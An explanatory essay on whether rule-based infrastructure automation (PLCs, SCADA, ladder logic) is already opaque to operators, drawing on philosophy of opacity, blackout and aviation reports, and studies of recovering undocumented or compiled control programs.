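# Whether rule-based infrastructure automation is already opaque to its operators

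## How automated infrastructure is controlled, and by whom

Electric grids, waterworks, railways and factories run for most of the day without anyone operating a valve or switch by hand. Computers read sensors, compare the readings with limits that engineers set, and start pumps or open circuit breakers when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office computing. Most of it is rule-based automation, meaning control software whose behaviour follows from conditions and settings that people wrote.

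Engineers can also build a learned controller, whose behaviour is determined by numbers that an optimisation procedure has fitted to data or to a simulation. Critics object that the operator, the person who runs the plant or grid in real time, will not understand such a controller. They assume that operators do understand rule-based controllers. Whether they do depends partly on people and firms, but answering that question starts with how the older equipment works.

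### From a sensor to the control room and back

At an unstaffed pumping station, a level sensor in a tank that collects drainage water sends a reading, such as 81% full, by wire to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer in a cabinet on the site. The PLC's program switches on the pump when the reading reaches a stored limit. The sensor, controller and pump motor form what NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes as a control loop. This loop runs entirely on site, so the pump starts without approval from the control room and will normally start even if the link to the control room is down.

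Operators in the control room monitor remote sites through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects field data and carries commands back. A central control server polls each site at a set interval (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. It also checks for urgent signals that a site's own alarm system sends between polls. The server stores each reading, checks it against the range its programmers set as acceptable, and passes it to the human-machine interface. In a modern control room, this is a set of graphics screens that show the operator, for example, a tank symbol, a number and a pump that has changed colour.

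The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of alarm. Status alarms signal that a switch or breaker has changed position or is not where it should be, and limit alarms signal that a measured quantity has gone above or below a preset value. Control rooms need both because no one can watch every reading at once. Operators therefore depend on the alarms to direct their attention, and on the people who chose the limits.

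A command follows the same path in reverse. An operator who expects heavy rain and wants the pump to start earlier might type a new limit of 70% at the screen. The control server sends the limit to the site, where the PLC stores it. The operator has changed only the limit, and the PLC's program will use it in its own conditions to determine whether the pump should run.

Power grids add another layer, the energy management system (EMS), the software dispatchers use to monitor the network and control generation. Field units at substations send breaker positions, voltages and power flows every few seconds to every few minutes. Since measurements never cover the whole network, many control centres run a state estimator, a mathematical model that uses the available readings to compute the voltages and flows everywhere else. Contingency analysis then simulates what would happen if a given line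 or generator failed next. Much of what a grid operator sees on screen is therefore calculated, and the Task Force notes that wrong data on the condition of the network can prevent the estimator from finding a solution.

### The scan cycle and ladder logic

A PLC does not wait for events. It runs its whole program over and over, in what engineers call the scan cycle. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on software that checks PLC programs for errors, sets out the steps:

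1. Read all inputs into memory.
2. Run the program from the first line to the last.
3. Write the results to the physical outputs.
4. Handle communications with other equipment.
5. Start again.

One cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The inputs stay frozen while the program runs, as the companion paper *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains, so a change that arrives just after the inputs are read has to wait for the next cycle. When the control room polls once a minute, a PLC with a 100-millisecond cycle runs its program 600 times between polls, and the operator sees the state after only one of those runs.

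Many of these programs are written in ladder logic, a graphical language that imitates the wiring diagrams of the electrical relays that PLCs replaced. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes its parts. Two vertical lines stand for power rails, and each horizontal rung between them is one rule. Contacts on the rung are conditions. One kind passes power when a variable is true, and the other when it is false. Contacts in a row are combined with "and", while those on parallel branches are combined with "or". A coil at the right-hand end stores the result. An electrician who has never programmed a computer can follow a rung, and drawings like these are much of the reason rule-based automation has a reputation for being understandable.

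### One rule for a drain pump

The pump in the tank could run on a single rung:

RUN = (HIGH or RUN) and not LOW and not TRIP

HIGH is true when the tank is above 80%, and LOW is true when it is below 30%. TRIP is true when the motor's protection has detected a fault such as an overload. RUN appears on both sides because the PLC uses its value from the previous scan, on the right, to compute the value it is about to store, on the left. So the pump starts when the tank is high, continues running once started, and stops when the tank is low or the motor trips. The wide gap between 30% and 80% keeps the motor from starting and stopping every few seconds, as it would if the same level triggered both.

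Here is one filling and emptying of the tank, with TRIP false throughout.

| Moment | Level | HIGH | LOW | RUN before the scan | RUN after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 50% | false | false | false | false |
| Full enough to start | 81% | true | false | false | true |
| Emptying | 50% | false | false | true | true |
| Empty enough to stop | 29% | false | true | true | false |
| Filling again | 50% | false | false | false | false |

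At 50% the pump is off in two rows and on in another, although the sensor reading and the rule are the same in all three. When HIGH, LOW and TRIP are all false, the formula reduces to RUN = RUN, so the pump stays as it was. Its state depends on one stored bit, set by whichever limit the water crossed last, and the level gauge does not display that bit.

Most operators would have a pump symbol on the screen that supplies the missing bit. With it they can predict what the pump will do next, but they can't always explain what it is doing now. Suppose the motor trips as the tank drains past 50%, and RUN goes false. The operator resets the trip and TRIP goes false again, but the pump stays off because the rule won't restart it until the water rises back above 80%. An operator who comes on shift at that point finds a pump with no fault sitting idle in a half-full tank, just as it would on an ordinary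 day while the tank was filling, and can tell the two cases apart only by checking the event log.

An experienced operator can solve this small puzzle in a moment, but it gets harder with more tanks. Twenty such tanks, all at 50%, can have 2^20, or just over a million, combinations of pumps on and off. If the tanks are independent, that figure overstates the difficulty, because the operator can check them one at a time. The number of combinations starts to matter when one rule uses another rule's stored bit as a condition.

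Testers face the same difficulty. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which evaluates PLC programs written by language models, notes that a test must specify the sequence of inputs, the starting values, the passage of time and which scans to observe. A single set of sensor readings does not determine the correct output, because timers and counters carry values from one scan to the next. The order of the rungs also matters, because a later rung reads what an earlier one has just written.

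Dantas and colleagues found an example of that last effect in a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board. The program has two rungs and five variables. The push buttons should work as a toggle, so that one press turns the light on and the next turns it off. When someone presses a button, the toggle is off, so the first coil sets it. The toggle is now on, so the next coil clears it in the same scan. As a result, the buttons can never turn on the light. The drawing shows every contact and coil but not the order of execution, which causes the fault. A person pressing the button would notice the fault at once, though not the reason for it. A similar fault in an interlock that acts only in an emergency could go unnoticed for longer, because the interlock is used less often.

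### Who knows what

Being able to read a rung of ladder logic also matters little to people who never see one. The operator knows the process, including how fast the tank fills in a storm and what is normal at four in the morning, but sees the control program mainly as readings, limits and alarms on a screen. The control engineer maintains the program and can open it on an engineering workstation. One person may do both jobs in a small waterworks, while the operator and engineer for a large grid control centre may work in different buildings.

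The people who run a site often did not write its control program. An integrator, a contractor who assembles equipment from several makers into one working system, may have written the site's logic and then moved on. The vendor wrote the underlying software, including function blocks and alarm processing for which the site may not have the source code. NIST says that vendors usually make the software changes in operational technology because its control algorithms are specialised, and that support usually comes from a single vendor. It estimates the equipment's typical lifetime at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. A control program can easily still be in use after everyone who worked on its first version has left.

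Investigators arrive after a failure and have logs, interviews and months to study a few minutes of events. They often establish facts that nobody on duty could have stated. Readers can easily forget this because the reports make the machinery look perfectly intelligible.

Knowledge of an automated system can be spread unevenly among the people who run it, as it was on the day of the 2003 blackout. That afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. By three o'clock, automatic pages had alerted its computer staff that servers were down, but the staff had not told the control room. Neither group knew that the alarms had stopped. The Task Force reports that FirstEnergy and the software's vendor, General Electric, worked out the necessary remedy in a support call late that day, after the power had gone out.

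### What a learned controller is

A learned controller can replace the PLC program in the control loop or advise it. It takes readings as inputs, perhaps with a rain forecast added, and returns the same kind of output as the PLC program, pump on or pump off. It computes that output with a mathematical function, usually a neural network, whose result depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Nobody writes these individually. In reinforcement learning, a common method for control problems, a training program runs the controller against a simulated plant, scores the results with a reward formula, and adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward. *Controlling dynamics of stochastic systems with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the usual division into a training phase, in which the parameters change, and a later phase, in which they are fixed and the network runs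 as the controller.

People still write the reward that a learned controller is trained to maximize. In *Backstepping-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Wide-Range Saint-Venant Canal Regulation* (2026), a study of water control in canals, the reward balances accurate tracking of the target against smooth action and control effort. One reason to want learned controllers is that they settled the canal after a large disturbance, which a conventional controller derived by hand from a model of the canal failed to do, although the conventional controller had the smallest errors near normal conditions. Training took only 32 to 41 minutes. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 700,000 simulated training steps for a controller at a pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill.

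*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated test problems, includes a fairly direct counterpart to the drain pump. In one problem, the pumps of a water system run either on written default rules or under a trained neural network that decides once an hour. The neural network did better, mostly by acting more cautiously and so reducing the risk of tank overflow, but the simulation does not settle how either controller would handle a stuck sensor. The neural network has two layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards. With four inputs and two possible outputs, a network of that shape still has 4,610 parameters, compared with two settings, 80 and 30, in the drain-pump rule.

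Fixed parameters do not adjust as pumps wear and towns grow, although an engineer who typed in a limit of 80% ten years ago can at least find it and change it. Process models can also become outdated, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with agencies from six other countries, lists their drift over time among the risks.

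The learned controller may be simpler than the written rule in one respect. A plain network with fixed parameters, no stored state and only the water level as input will give the same answer at 50% every time, provided it always chooses its best-scoring action. The written rule fits on one line, and an operator could learn it in a minute if anyone showed it to them, but its answer at 50% can vary because it also depends on a stored bit that the gauge doesn't show. A critic who calls the learned controller opaque could be comparing the two formulas on paper, or what the person on shift can find out about each controller while it runs.

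## What makes a control system opaque, and to whom

Philosophers of science have argued for some twenty years about what makes a computation opaque. Most of them were thinking of scientists who run a climate simulation or a neural network and cannot follow how it reached its result. An operator usually has less time and fewer tools than a scientist, and no access to the program, so the philosophers' definitions need some adjusting to fit a control room.

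### Definitions written for scientists

Most later accounts of opacity start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if "X does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

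Not knowing one element of E is enough to make a process opaque, so the drain pump is opaque both to an operator who knows everything about it except its stored bit and to a visitor who has never seen a pump. Humphreys notes that readers who want degrees of opacity can define partial and full opacity themselves. The bigger difficulty is deciding what belongs in E. Humphreys says only that this depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician needs and another finds too trivial to count. If E includes the wiring and the sensor's calibration, the drain pump is opaque to almost everyone who works with it.

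Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a paper on machine-learning algorithms, sorts opacity by its source. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list Burrell's three sources as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity, but credits her with the practical point that the remedy should depend on the source. A vendor can end secrecy by publishing its code, and a course in ladder logic can help an operator who can't read the program, but neither helps much when the program is too large for anyone to understand.

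All three sources of opacity occur in control rooms, but none of them accounts for the drain pump's stored bit. The bit is opaque because the level gauge doesn't show it, not because it is secret or hard to understand.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, works from the other side and asks what a person would have to know for a system to be transparent. She separates three kinds of knowledge:

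- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. For the drain pump, that means knowing the conditions on which it starts and stops.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code brings this about, including why RUN appears on both sides of the rung.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and input data. Here it would include the value of the stored bit and whether the sensor was reading correctly.

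A person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer at home with a printout of the rung has the first two but cannot tell whether the pump is running. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Only run transparency would reveal this fault, because it is not in the code.

Creel also disputes Humphreys's claim that computations are opaque partly because they run too fast for people to follow. She replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow live, yet anyone competent can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The same holds for a PLC that runs its program ten times a second. But her analysis covers only skilled and knowledgeable people, and she expressly leaves out concealment and users who cannot understand what they are shown. Those omissions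 make sense in a paper about science, but they exclude many of the cases that matter in a waterworks.

(Other philosophers, Boge and Søgaard among them, have drawn finer distinctions for neural networks.)

### Five questions from the control room

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and says earlier discussions paid too little attention to who finds a system opaque and to what extent. For operators, opacity also depends on the question they are trying to answer, since someone can know exactly what a pump is doing without knowing why.

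Pilots have already asked most of the questions that operators have about an opaque control system. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA, collects what airline crews said about cockpit automation when they described incidents, extending a list from Wiener (1989). Crews wanted to know what the automation was doing now, what it would do next, how they had got into this mode and why it did what it did. For a control room, the last two questions can be treated as one, because an operator who learns why a pump is off has usually learned how it came to be off.

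Two questions need adding. A pilot starts asking when the aircraft does something odd, whereas a pump that ought to start and doesn't may attract no attention at all, so operators also need to know whether the equipment is working. And when they can't answer a question themselves, they need to know whether it is worth calling someone. The list is then:

1. Is it working?
2. What is it doing?
3. Why is it doing that?
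4. What will it do next?
5. Could anyone find out?

A system is opaque to a person on one of these questions, at a given time, if that person cannot answer the question using what they could see, look up or learn by telephone in the time they have. A lucky guess does not count as an answer. This definition is narrower than Humphreys's because the person needs to know only the elements that bear on the question. It also allows the same controller to be opaque to an operator on one question and clear on another, and the reverse may be true for the next shift.

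One example is when the drain pump sits idle in a half-full tank and the screen shows no fault. The fifth question is in the last column.

| Question | Operator at the screen | Engineer with only the program | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it working? | Probably, but a stuck sensor would look the same | Cannot tell | Anyone who goes and looks in the tank |
| What is it doing? | It is off | Cannot tell, since the rule allows on or off at 50% | The operator |
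| Why is it off? | Cannot tell without the event log | Can list the possible reasons but not pick one | Anyone with the log, if the log recorded the trip |
| What will it do next? | Start above 80%, if they know the limit | Start above 80% if it is off, stop below 30% if it is on | The operator, or the engineer after a phone call |

The stuck sensor is the most troublesome entry. If the sensor sticks at 50%, HIGH and LOW both stay false, RUN stays false, and the tank fills and overflows with the pump off. The PLC follows its rule correctly on every scan. The screen shows a half-full tank and an idle pump, just as on a dry day, so an operator asked why the pump was off would give the explanation for a half-full tank, which is wrong here. A second sensor would expose the fault, and a reading that stays perfectly flat during a storm might too, if anyone thought to look at it.

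"Why" also has two meanings. Müller points out that people who ask it about an automated decision often want a justification as well as a cause. The pump may be idle because the water has not reached 80%. The limit may be 80 rather than 70 because an engineer wanted fewer motor starts, or because it was the supplier's default and nobody ever thought about it. The rung contains the number but not the reason for it, so even a perfect reading of the program would not explain the choice.

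Even when a rule is simple, it may be impossible to find out why the system behaved as it did. If the site doesn't log trips, and the operator who reset the motor has forgotten doing so, nobody can later establish why the pump was idle that night. More intelligence or training would not help, because the record never existed. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not come from the limits of the person looking. The argument concerns computational methods such as simulation and machine learning, but an unlogged trip on a one-line rule seems to be a simple example of the same thing.

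### A sealed box and a million lines

People tend to run opacity together with complexity, and two imaginary suppliers help to pull them apart.

If a supplier sells the drain-pump rule as a sealed unit, with wires for the level reading and the motor but no manual, an operator who watches it for a few days will work out the limits of 80% and 30%. But suppose the box also contains a second rule, which locks the motor out after 10,000 starts until a technician resets it. At six starts a day, the lockout comes after a little over four and a half years. Until then the box behaves exactly like one without the lockout, so the operator can't discover the second rule by watching. When the motor locks, the operator can't say why the pump has stopped or what it will do next, though the supplier could explain it in one phone call.

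Müller calls this shallow opacity, in which the user doesn't know but someone else does, or could if they wanted to. The term fits because the supplier could easily end the opacity. But for an operator whose tank is overflowing while the supplier's office is closed, it is as bad as any other kind.

The other supplier publishes all one million lines of a large plant's control program to engineers who can read them. At ten seconds a line, one reading would take about 2,800 hours, or 69 working weeks of 40 hours. By the end, the reader would have forgotten the beginning and would have considered each line only on its own. A million lines form about 500 billion pairs. In nearly all of them the two lines are unrelated, but the reader does not know in advance which pairs are the exceptions.

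Creel uses the same sort of arithmetic to argue that a program isn't transparent just because a person could check every step. Past a certain length nobody will check every step, and someone who did might still not know how the steps work together. Tracing one path successfully isn't enough either, because the easiest path to trace might go straight to an error message, and following it wouldn't amount to understanding the program. The engineers need a model of the whole, such as a diagram of the parts and how they affect one another. Zerilli, whose terms Duede (2022) adopts in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, would call a system like this intelligible but not fathomable, because people can make out each relationship in it but can't grasp the whole straight away.

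Publication does not guarantee that experts will find even plain mistakes. Creel describes two standard cosmology software packages, CLASS and CAMB, that compute the same quantities. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through both and noticed that the results disagreed, which led them to coding errors the field had not known about. An operator with two level sensors can also notice when their readings disagree.

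Still, the million lines are less opaque than the sealed box on some questions. An engineer can search them for the lines that can switch on pump 4, and will often have an answer within a few hours, while the owner of the sealed box has nothing to search. The operator on shift has neither the engineer's tools nor the time to search, so both systems may be equally opaque to them on why a pump has stopped.

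Creel's account of climate models gives some reason to doubt Müller's claim that only machine learning produces systems opaque to the experts themselves. Competent people write these models by hand and extend them over many years, adding what programmers call kludges, local fixes that work but have no principled justification. Enough kludges can change what the whole program computes, so that the people who wrote it no longer know which algorithm it implements. This shows that people can lose track of what their own rules do in combination, although a climate model is not a control program and the example does not show how often this happens in industry.

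### Opaque and reliable

Opacity is about what a person can find out about a system, which is separate from reliability, or how often the system does what it should. For example, the stairwell-light program that Dantas and colleagues examined is short and readable, but its buttons never work.

Philosophers who call themselves computational reliabilists, by contrast, hold that people may trust an algorithm they do not understand, provided it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of this view for images of black holes, but require independent checks by other methods. Duede makes a related point about mathematics. A neural network predicted one property of knots from several others with about 78% accuracy, compared with about 25% by chance, and this result suggested where mathematicians might look for a theorem. They did not need to understand the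 network, because any theorem would rest on its proof.

How far this carries over to infrastructure depends on how often the equipment has to act. If a controller has acted correctly n times out of n, and each occasion was independent and equally difficult, the standard 95% upper limit on its chance of failure is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A pump that has started properly once a day for ten years has n = 3,650, and the limit on its failure rate is about 0.08%. Most operators could reasonably accept not knowing how it works. An emergency interlock that has acted three times in those ten years has n = 3, and the limit is 63%, so despite its perfect record it could still fail more than half the time. Engineers can add to the record by testing the interlock, but only in conditions they have thought of. For equipment that rarely acts, the track record alone is not enough, and somebody has to be able to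 explain why the equipment should work.

### Whether prediction is enough

One could object that operators know enough if they can say what the equipment is doing and what it will do next, and that knowing how it works is the engineer's job. Most people drive without being able to describe a gearbox. Humphreys notes a long-standing dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its display is accurate.

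The objection is largely right on ordinary days, and aviation offers some support for it. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a set of basic modes, left them to learn the rest in service, and relied on recipes more than anyone liked. Coordination between crews and automation did break down, but most breakdowns had no significant consequences because skilled people compensated.

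But crews working from a wrong prediction seldom discovered it from their displays. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally noticed only when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and that this could leave too little time to recover. Their evidence comes from 1990s airliners and doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a waterworks, but the stuck sensor shows how it could. An operator who predicts that the pump will start at 80% knows the rule correctly and will never see anything on the screen that conflicts with the prediction, because the reading never reaches 80%.

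The idle pump causes a different problem, because the rule gives the same prediction whether or not the motor has tripped. An operator who cares only about the pump's next action therefore has no reason to check. But an operator who knows that the motor tripped on an overload might send an electrician before the evening's rain, since it could overload again.

A defender of the objection can reasonably reply that this is still prediction, only better, since it accounts for the motor as well as the rule. But that reply concedes most of the original claim. To predict well when something is wrong, the operator now needs to know why the pump stopped, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism. How much they need depends on the plant and on how long they have before the tank overflows.

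## Control programs whose meaning has been lost

An engineer can explain the drain pump from its rung partly because the rung contains names such as HIGH and TRIP. Some sites no longer have a copy of their control program with the names in it, or have one that stopped matching the equipment years ago. The PLC still runs every rule, but some of the rules are undocumented logic, meaning that nobody at the site can say what they are for. In that case, the engineer may be no more able than the operator to explain why a pump is off.

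### How the records fall behind

In Plant Engineering's *Migrating legacy PLC programs to modern PLC hardware*, engineer Raju Nair describes how initially accurate documentation of control programs usually becomes unreliable. Water and wastewater plants on small budgets keep obsolete equipment running with quick fixes that staff don't always record. These plants have also let programmers work in their own styles, while amusement parks and drug makers require paperwork for program changes. Some owners have no current backup, or can't copy the program out of the PLC at all, and their technicians go back to worn printouts of the original code. Nair's employer sells control system upgrades, so he has some reason to emphasize the bad cases.

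The person who makes a fix usually knows exactly why. Suppose an electrician adds a contact one night so that a pump will ignore a broken float switch, and plans to document it later. If the electrician forgets and eventually retires, the contact stays in the program and nobody left at the site knows why it is there.

Other changes do not appear in the program. Engineering software lets a technician force an input, which means fixing its value in the PLC's memory regardless of the sensor reading. Forcing has proper uses. When Nair's firm tested a converted water treatment system, its engineers had to force or simulate some permissives, the conditions that must hold before equipment may start. A technician can get much the same effect by wiring two terminals together. If nobody removes the force or the wire afterwards, the printed program still shows a working condition while the PLC treats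 it as permanently true, and an engineer who reads the rung will predict the wrong behaviour. Many PLCs have a warning light for an active force, but not for a wire.

There seems to be no official figure for the age of the PLCs in service or for the share that run without documentation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that operational networks frequently contain obsolete products because systems stay in use so long, but this is a judgement, not a count. The closest figures come from Copia Automation, which sells software for managing PLC code. It reports that 79% of respondents called ad hoc fixes in industrial programming commonplace, and adds that nobody tracks these changes. The respondents were 200 US executives, according to Automation World's *Two Factors Lead Manufacturers to Lose $126 Million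 per Shutdown* (2024), and executives may not know what happens in the control cabinets. In later figures from Copia Automation, 44% of teams managed their code with the version control that office programmers use, 40% with manual spreadsheets and 27% with files on personal drives. These sources don't show how many running programs contain rules that nobody can explain.

Governments have started to ask for better records. CISA (2025) and its British and other partners published guidance on keeping a "definitive record", which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) defines as a continually updated and accurate view of a system. The guidance, NCSC's *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, encourages integrators and manufacturers to supply comprehensive documentation free of charge, which should help with new equipment. For an old site, a complete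 list of devices and connections would be a large improvement, but the site could probably finish one without explaining what any of its control programs do.

### A rule without its names

Nick Bozzelli, an engineer at an integrator, had to move a program from a PLC-5, an old Allen-Bradley controller, to a newer model. He writes in *The Journey of Reviving an Un-Commented Code* (Automation World, 2021) that the code had hundreds of rungs and no routine names, tag (variable) labels or rung comments. He calls this a common problem with older PLCs. The processor needs only memory addresses to run, so the names and comments stay in a project file on an engineer's computer. An engineer who uploads the program (copies it out of the PLC) gets the names back only if a commented copy is already open, and Bozzelli's customer had no such copy.

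The effect is easy to see on the drain pump. With names, and with the two comparisons written out, the program is:

HIGH = LEVEL > 80

LOW = LEVEL < 30

RUN = (HIGH or RUN) and not LOW and not TRIP

After an upload without the project file, it might look like this:

B3/7 = N7:12 > 80

B3/8 = N7:12 < 30

O:002/03 = (B3/7 or O:002/03) and not B3/8 and not I:001/04

The PLC runs both versions identically. An engineer who knows the notation can tell that I is an input, O an output, B a stored bit and N a number, and can work out exactly when the output will switch on and off. But the engineer can't tell from these three lines which machine they control. The same lines could run a cooling fan, with N7:12 as an oil temperature and I:001/04 as a door switch.

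Now suppose that the last line ends with one more condition, "and not B3/21". A search shows that only one other rung writes B3/21, and that it copies the state of input I:003/02. The wire from that input ends in an empty junction box. It may once have led to a stop button for a contractor working on the outlet pipe, or to a river gauge, so that the rule stopped the pump from discharging into a flood. The engineer can describe exactly how the condition works and can see that it has no effect at present, because the input is always off. Someone should delete the condition if it was for the contractor, but if it was for the river gauge, the site has lost a protection and someone should reconnect the gauge.

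### Forty stored bits

Even with all the names in place, an engineer who reads the rules one at a time can miss what they do together. Take two tanks whose pumps share a generator that can carry only one motor:

PUMP1 = WAIT1 and not WAIT2

PUMP2 = WAIT2 and not WAIT1

WAIT1 is a latched bit, which means it stays on until something clears it. It turns on when tank 1 rises above 80% and clears when the tank falls below 30%. WAIT2 does the same for tank 2. Each rung on its own is a reasonable precaution against overloading the generator.

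On most days only one tank fills at a time and the rules work. But suppose tank 1 has drained to 60% when a storm pushes tank 2 past 80%. WAIT2 comes on, so pump 1 stops. Pump 2 can't start, because WAIT1 is still on. With both pumps off, neither tank can drain to 30%, so neither bit can clear, and both tanks eventually overflow.

Two latched bits have four combinations, and here one of the four is bad. A program with 40 latched bits has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible internal states for the same sensor readings. A PLC that entered a new state on every scan, at ten scans a second, would need nearly 3,500 years to go through them all.

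Most of those states will never occur, and an engineer can check unrelated parts of a program separately, as with the twenty independent tanks. If the 40 bits form 20 pairs and each bit affects only its partner, there are 20 × 4 = 80 combinations to check. In an uncommented program, though, much of the missing knowledge is which bits affect which. Checking software like the kind Dantas and colleagues built can help, but someone has to specify which states are bad, and that depends on knowing what the bits represent. Anyone who knows that the outputs are pumps, for example, would suspect "both tanks high and both pumps off".

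### Recovering a program by hand

Engineers have been reconstructing control programs for a long time, and most of the work still happens on site. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025), a study of turning ladder logic into charts that show a process as a sequence of steps, cites a 1992 conference paper on "design recovery for relay ladder logic".

Recovering a program's meaning starts with an inventory of its inputs and outputs, because those addresses are connected to physical devices. Bozzelli advises labelling them from the electrical drawings before working on the rest of the code. Where the drawings are wrong, somebody has to trace the wire. If the wire from terminal I:001/04 runs to a motor's overload relay, for example, the input comes from that relay and not from a fan. When the program uses an input that the drawings don't show, Bozzelli treats that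 as a sign that the drawings are out of date.

The engineer can then work inward by cross-referencing, which means listing every rung that reads or writes a given address. If O:002/03 drives a drain pump, and the pump starts when some number reaches 80, that number is probably the level in the tank. Bozzelli notes that a routine with one output to open a valve, two inputs that report the valve's position and little other logic almost certainly controls that valve, and that all the valves in a program probably use the same pattern. The operators' screens can also supply names, because each symbol on a screen refers to a tag. Bozzelli once guessed that some logic controlled the swap between two compressors, and found the matching tags on the old screens.

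He was also lucky that a similar system on the same site had a newer, commented program, which he could match to roughly 60% of his own code. The screen tags helped greatly with the remaining 40%. His account doesn't include an estimate of how many of his final labels were right. An engineer with an unusual process and no screens would have a harder time.

Engineers can confirm a label by watching the live process, for instance by seeing N7:12 rise as the tank fills. But they see only what happens while they watch, and the rules for a flood or a failed generator may not act for years. For those, engineers ask the people who have worked there longest. Bozzelli asks operators about any odd behaviour they have noticed. Operators' memories are useful but hard to check, and Nair warns of disputes after an upgrade when somebody insists the plant used to work differently and nobody can prove it.

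Simulation is a stricter check, in which the engineer feeds the same inputs to the old program and the replacement, one scan at a time, and compares the outputs. The engineer then tests the replacement on the plant. Plant Engineering describes two such projects. At a wastewater plant with well-documented programs, Nair's firm replaced one PLC a day, spending about 20 minutes on the hardware and the rest of the day on the software and tests. At a water treatment plant with nine PLCs, the original supplier had stopped supporting the process, and the owner had partly commented copies of only some of the programs. The engineers first had to verify that these copies matched what was running, and the owner scheduled a long shutdown. The plants differed in other ways too, so documentation may explain only some of the difference between the projects.

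An owner can also avoid most of this work by using a conversion tool, which translates an old program for a new PLC without anyone having to understand it. Nair favours conversion over rewriting from scratch because a rewrite can drop a function that nobody knew was there. That advice is sensible, but it means a rule nobody can explain may keep running for as long as the new PLC lasts.

Language models have also started to do this conversion between vendors. Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026), in *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, trained one to turn Rockwell ladder programs into Siemens ones. It translated 396 of 437 program elements (90.6%) correctly. Of the 64 rungs, 58 were correct, four were partly right or wrong, and two were untranslated. The researchers tested only one program, a shift register, which moves bits along a row, and they do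 not report running the two versions on the same inputs. Someone would still have to find the six faulty rungs, which is much easier for a person who knows what the original was supposed to do.

### Recovering a program from compiled code

Sometimes the only surviving copy of a control program is compiled, or translated from what the engineer wrote into machine instructions for the PLC's processor. Owners run into this problem when they replace old equipment, and investigators do when they need to establish what a PLC was running at the time of an incident. Tools for reading ordinary compiled software work poorly on PLC programs because vendors use their own undocumented file formats.

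In *ICSREF*, Keliris and Maniatakos (2018) automated part of the job for version 2 of CODESYS, a programming system used, by their estimate, in at least 20% of the world's PLCs. Their tool splits the compiled file into its functions and builds a control-flow graph, which shows which parts can pass control to which. It can also recognise standard library functions by their instructions, because PLC compilers optimise so little that the same function nearly always compiles to the same sequence.

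They tested the tool on 1,704 small programs of their own, each with a call to one library function, and the recovered graph matched the source code every time. They then ran it on 266 realistic programs, mostly from public repositories. An average-sized one took about a minute. The graph was again correct in every case they checked, but they rigorously compared it with the source for only one program per author. The method also depends on detailed knowledge of how one compiler behaves. Even a correct graph could show that the drain-pump routine calls a timer without showing that the routine drains a tank.

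In *PLC-BinX*, Jia, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test that comes closer to recovering what a program means. Their software had to predict which tools had produced each of 2,431 compiled programs from four PLC platforms, and what kind of job each program did. It identified the tools correctly every time. It chose the right job from 22 categories, such as "sensors" or "time and date", for about 49% of the programs. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the programs in each category it found, was 49.18%. Under the same conditions, an earlier method that worked from the raw bytes scored 4.90%.

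Part of the difficulty is finding the control logic. On average, a file held only two or three functions that an engineer had written, among some 400 to 1,200 that the platform had added. The score was lowest, at 34.43%, on version 3 of CODESYS, where Jia and colleagues had to build their own tool to take the files apart. When they compared 100 of those files with the source, they found that the tool had recovered 272 of 317 functions. Some categories were also vague, including one for functions that fitted nowhere else, and others had few training examples. Even a perfect score would give an investigator only a label such as "calculations", which would not explain why a pump stopped.

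The same team's other tool, described in *PLC-Bin2Src* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026), ranks a folder of source programs by how well they match a compiled file, without reconstructing anything. On 2,358 files from the same four platforms, it ranked the right source first 95.89% of the time and in the top five 99.66% of the time. This could be a real help to a site with a drive full of old versions and no idea which one is running.

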